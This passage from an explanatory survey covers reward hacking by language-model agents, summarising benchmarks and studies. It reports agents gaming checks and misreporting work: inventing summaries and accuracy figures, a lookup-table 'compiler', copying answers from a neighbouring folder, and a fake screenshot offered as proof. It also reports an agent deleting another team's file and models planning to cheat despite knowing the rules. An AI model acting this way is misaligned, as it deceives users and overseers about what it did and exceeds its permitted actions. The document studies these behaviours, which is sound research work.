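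### Correcting the score after it has failed

A penalty and worst-case training both leave the proxy as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct it instead, using the behaviour that optimisation produces:

1. Train an agent on the current proxy.
2. Show people examples of its behaviour next to examples from a reference policy, and ask which they prefer.
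3. Train a neural network to output a correction, which is added to the proxy. Where the proxy ranked two examples wrongly, the correction mainly lowers the score of the worse one.
4. Repeat with the corrected proxy.

Human review of the agent's behaviour provides information that the original correlation lacked about what happens once an agent optimises the score. A person who sees a car parked on the on-ramp will immediately reject that behaviour, even though they might never have thought to forbid it.

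In the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators and a small grid world, the method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, including penalties for deviating from the reference policy. The reference policy only provides a contrast, so it does not have to be good. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy was a randomly initialised network. It also needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

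A program, rather than people, generated the preferences in these experiments from the true reward, with some random noise, so the results do not show how well the method works with raters who have systematic biases or cannot tell which behaviour is better. The corrected proxies for traffic and the pandemic still worked when the researchers optimised them for longer than they had during the repair. In the insulin task, the patient's results eventually got worse again, probably because further optimisation led to behaviour that none of the comparisons had covered.

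## Loophole-finding in today's language-model agents

The CoastRunners agent had only a score to guide it. A language-model agent also gets instructions in ordinary language, and its training text contains many examples of what people mean by such instructions. It can often read files related to its task, sometimes including the program that will check its work.

An agent that reads the checking program may find an exploit on its first attempt, while a random search might need 100,000 tries. In one test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles and noticed that one of the files was empty. It read the checking program, which tested only the format of the answers, and made up a summary in that format.

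### Eight settings with an unintended way to score well

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests to measure reward hacking, including this one. They count an action as an exploit if it scores well and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Unlike Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, theirs does not require the score to correlate with the goal under ordinary behaviour.

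| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Leaving out the link for rating the conversation more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a new Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose file is empty |
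| Programming (easy problems, hard problems) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
| Multiple choice, answers | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Multiple choice, actions | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, a single decision cannot show whether a model exploited a loophole, so the researchers compared decisions across two versions of the same situation. If a model left out the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its exploit rate would be the difference, 20 percentage points.

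Every leading model the researchers tested used exploits at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All three now have successors. Some cases are debatable, since a model that reads which answer the grader prefers could take that preference as a request. The researchers point out that in most settings at least one model had a low rate, which suggests that models could recognise the intended behaviour.

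### What training for reasoning changes

Once a model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed and it receives no reward, so any tendency to exploit a score must come from earlier training. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program rewards correct answers, often to mathematics and coding problems.

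Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further in this way. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The smallest increase was in a pair where the first model had already learned from reasoning written by other reasoning models.

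On average, the rate roughly quadrupled (a 301% rise) in the three coding settings and rose by 43% in the other five. One possible reason is that the models had found similar exploits in coding problems during training and earned rewards for them. Another is that the training teaches a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits, even if it never rewarded one. The study's results don't separate these two explanations. Part of the increase also comes from greater ability, because some earlier models didn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything.

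### Exploits where honest work would succeed

In the data-entry and programming settings, no honest answer could pass every check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that an agent could complete honestly. The agents had to process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged records. A separate program recomputed the right answers and searched each run's record for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

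In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps by searching the log itself. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by copying the answers from a file it found in a neighbouring folder. The benchmark counts any reading of that folder as an exploit, although the instructions did not forbid it and a person might have taken the file for a legitimate index. In a case that is harder to excuse, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy, but it invented the figures and submitted an empty file as the model.

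Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero but learned mainly from example answers, had a rate of 0.6%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with those from the four pairs.

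Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding any new exploits. The median number of steps in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

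The rate rose for all 13 models, though each increase from zero is too small to be reliable on its own. The rate probably rose because the exploit stayed as easy as before while the honest route got longer, which is also what made the rug attractive to the cleaning robot. A model that never cheats on short tasks may therefore still cheat on long ones.

Thaman changed the environment by restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the files used for scoring and verifying each step. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Like earlier patches, they close gaps that somebody has already found, and Thaman expects them to achieve less as models get better at finding subtler gaps.

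### Thinking longer, and being told not to

More reasoning should increase exploits if they mostly result from planning, and reduce them if they are mostly reflexes that a model could reconsider. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak increase. All six models they compared had a higher exploit rate with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits. For the two Claude models, the rate was at or near its highest with no reasoning at all, so some of their exploits may have been reflexes.

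The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt forbidding the specific exploit. This lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the programming exploits fell only slightly. Allowing models to skip a task they couldn't do also worked in some cases. In the data-entry setting, invented answers fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for all the others. The researchers expect bans on specific exploits to help less in real use, where nobody knows every exploit in advance.

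*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger test of instructions, in which the security company Dreadnode had 22 models attempt 23 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. With an ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for example, counted as cheating. Dreadnode then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and in a stricter version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

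In another experiment, agents almost always respected a ban. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash software to repair. Each task contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The instructions forbade editing the tests, but the agents could stop or, for instance, ask a human for help. No agent edited a test in 150 runs, including some in which it read that another agent had done so. In 52 other runs, a message falsely claimed that the agent had permission, and the agent made a forbidden edit in three of them. These rates are uncertain because the tasks came from only seven repairs. Still, agents seem to find an explicit ban on editing one file, together with permission to give up, much easier to respect than a general request not to cheat.

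Other agents' behaviour matters far more when the boundary is unclear. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's submission, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. Vaid controlled what each agent saw, so these differences show an effect of exposure and not just a correlation. However, the instructions may have sounded like permission to cheat, which would help explain the contrast with Zhang's agents.

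### Software that passes its tests

Programmers who let agents write large programs can rarely read all the code, so they rely on automated tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how misleading these tests can be. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of its individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The measure is

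gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests differed widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also had large gaps.

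In the most extreme case, the agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the stored result for each test. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

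Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents had written each feature separately, and the features failed when a user combined them. One database could group rows and join tables correctly but could not group by a column from a joined table. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because much of the gap comes from unfinished or poorly designed work that the visible tests missed. These failures are more like an image classifier relying on a shortcut than the boat-racing agent circling a lagoon.

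Adding visible tests of combined features reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but increased the compiler's by 25. More tests apparently help when an agent can build the right thing and lacks only the signal to do so.

### How much current models differ

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

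| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest on the same scenarios, which chance cannot explain.

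The most capable models are among the least prone to reward hacking, so it does not seem to follow inevitably from training a capable model to score well. Rates also differ a lot between models from the same company, such as Claude Opus 5 and its successor. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its hacking exercises showed no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it attempted to cheat. It inferred that training methods matter a great deal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the rate of attempted cheating was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

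The opposing view is that the incentive to exploit a score is inherent, even if the rate of exploitation varies. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every score leaves something to exploit, and every model that AISI tested attempted to cheat at least sometimes. Low rates may depend on the kind of test. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the bottom of the table, edited a forbidden test in one of its 54 runs in Zhang's experiment, while the Claude models that scored zero on Thaman's standard tasks scored above zero on the harder ones. Training evidently can suppress most exploits in tasks of ordinary length. Nobody has shown that it removes the tendency, and KataGo's partial protection against ring attacks is a reason to expect gaps where tasks differ from those in training.

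### Whether models recognise an exploit as unintended

Misunderstanding what users want cannot explain all loophole-finding by language-model agents. The research organisation METR, which tests what AI agents can do, found that several companies' models were exploiting bugs in its scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when asked, the models rejected such strategies and showed that they knew users did not want them.

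An answer given afterwards is limited evidence, though, because a model may have learned what to say about cheating without that knowledge having affected what it did. Reasoning written before the action is more informative. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI models that, during training, planned to make a program report success without doing its work and added "Let's hack." AISI also found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own case as an acceptable exception.

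Many other cases are less clear. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, but the models often presented the exploit as an efficient way to do the job. AISI's models often wrote nothing about the cheating. When asked later, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

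Cheating is also common on long tasks. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found it in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that would take a person over eight hours. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, citing METR's findings, describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished. That choice is hard to explain unless the agent had some representation of what the user wanted to see.

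An experimenter could test for misunderstanding by explaining the task's purpose and seeing whether the agent stops using the exploit. The instruction studies come close to this, but their results are ambiguous. Dreadnode's strictest prompt also threatened automatic failure, which would deter an agent that was only maximising its score. A cleaner test would explain what the task is for without changing the expected score.

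### What better causal understanding would change

An agent that does not represent its designers' purpose needs a different remedy from one that represents it but still chooses the higher score. The two compilers show why: the real one passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, while the lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

If an agent aims for a working compiler but treats passing the visible tests as a reliable sign of one, it will prefer a lookup table that stores the test answers. If it learns that storing the answers changes the test results without changing how the program handles anything else, it will prefer the real compiler. Better causal understanding solves this problem, because the agent's mistake was to expect the correlation between passing the tests and being a working compiler to hold after an intervention on the test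 results.

Now suppose an agent aims only for the visible score instead. If it has not found the lookup table, it will write the real compiler. Once it learns how the tests check its output, it will switch to the table. The knowledge that corrected the first agent therefore makes this one's behaviour worse. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that a robust agent may acquire such knowledge, because it must learn a causal model of the variables that influence its payoff. If the payoff is a test result, these variables can include the test files and the checking program.

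Real agents may fall somewhere in between. If an agent gives weight w to the hidden result and 1 − w to the visible one, it prefers the real compiler when

43w + 53(1 − w) > 97(1 − w),

which requires w to be greater than about 0.51. More accurate knowledge of the four percentages leaves w where it is. Training can change it, in either direction. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

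The measurements show signs of both problems. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, which would be expected if much of the gap came from failing to understand what the software had to do. In AISI's measurements, more capable models did not cheat less often, and some models had identified the rule they went on to break. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, it could do more damage as models improve, because more capable agents can find exploits that are harder to detect.
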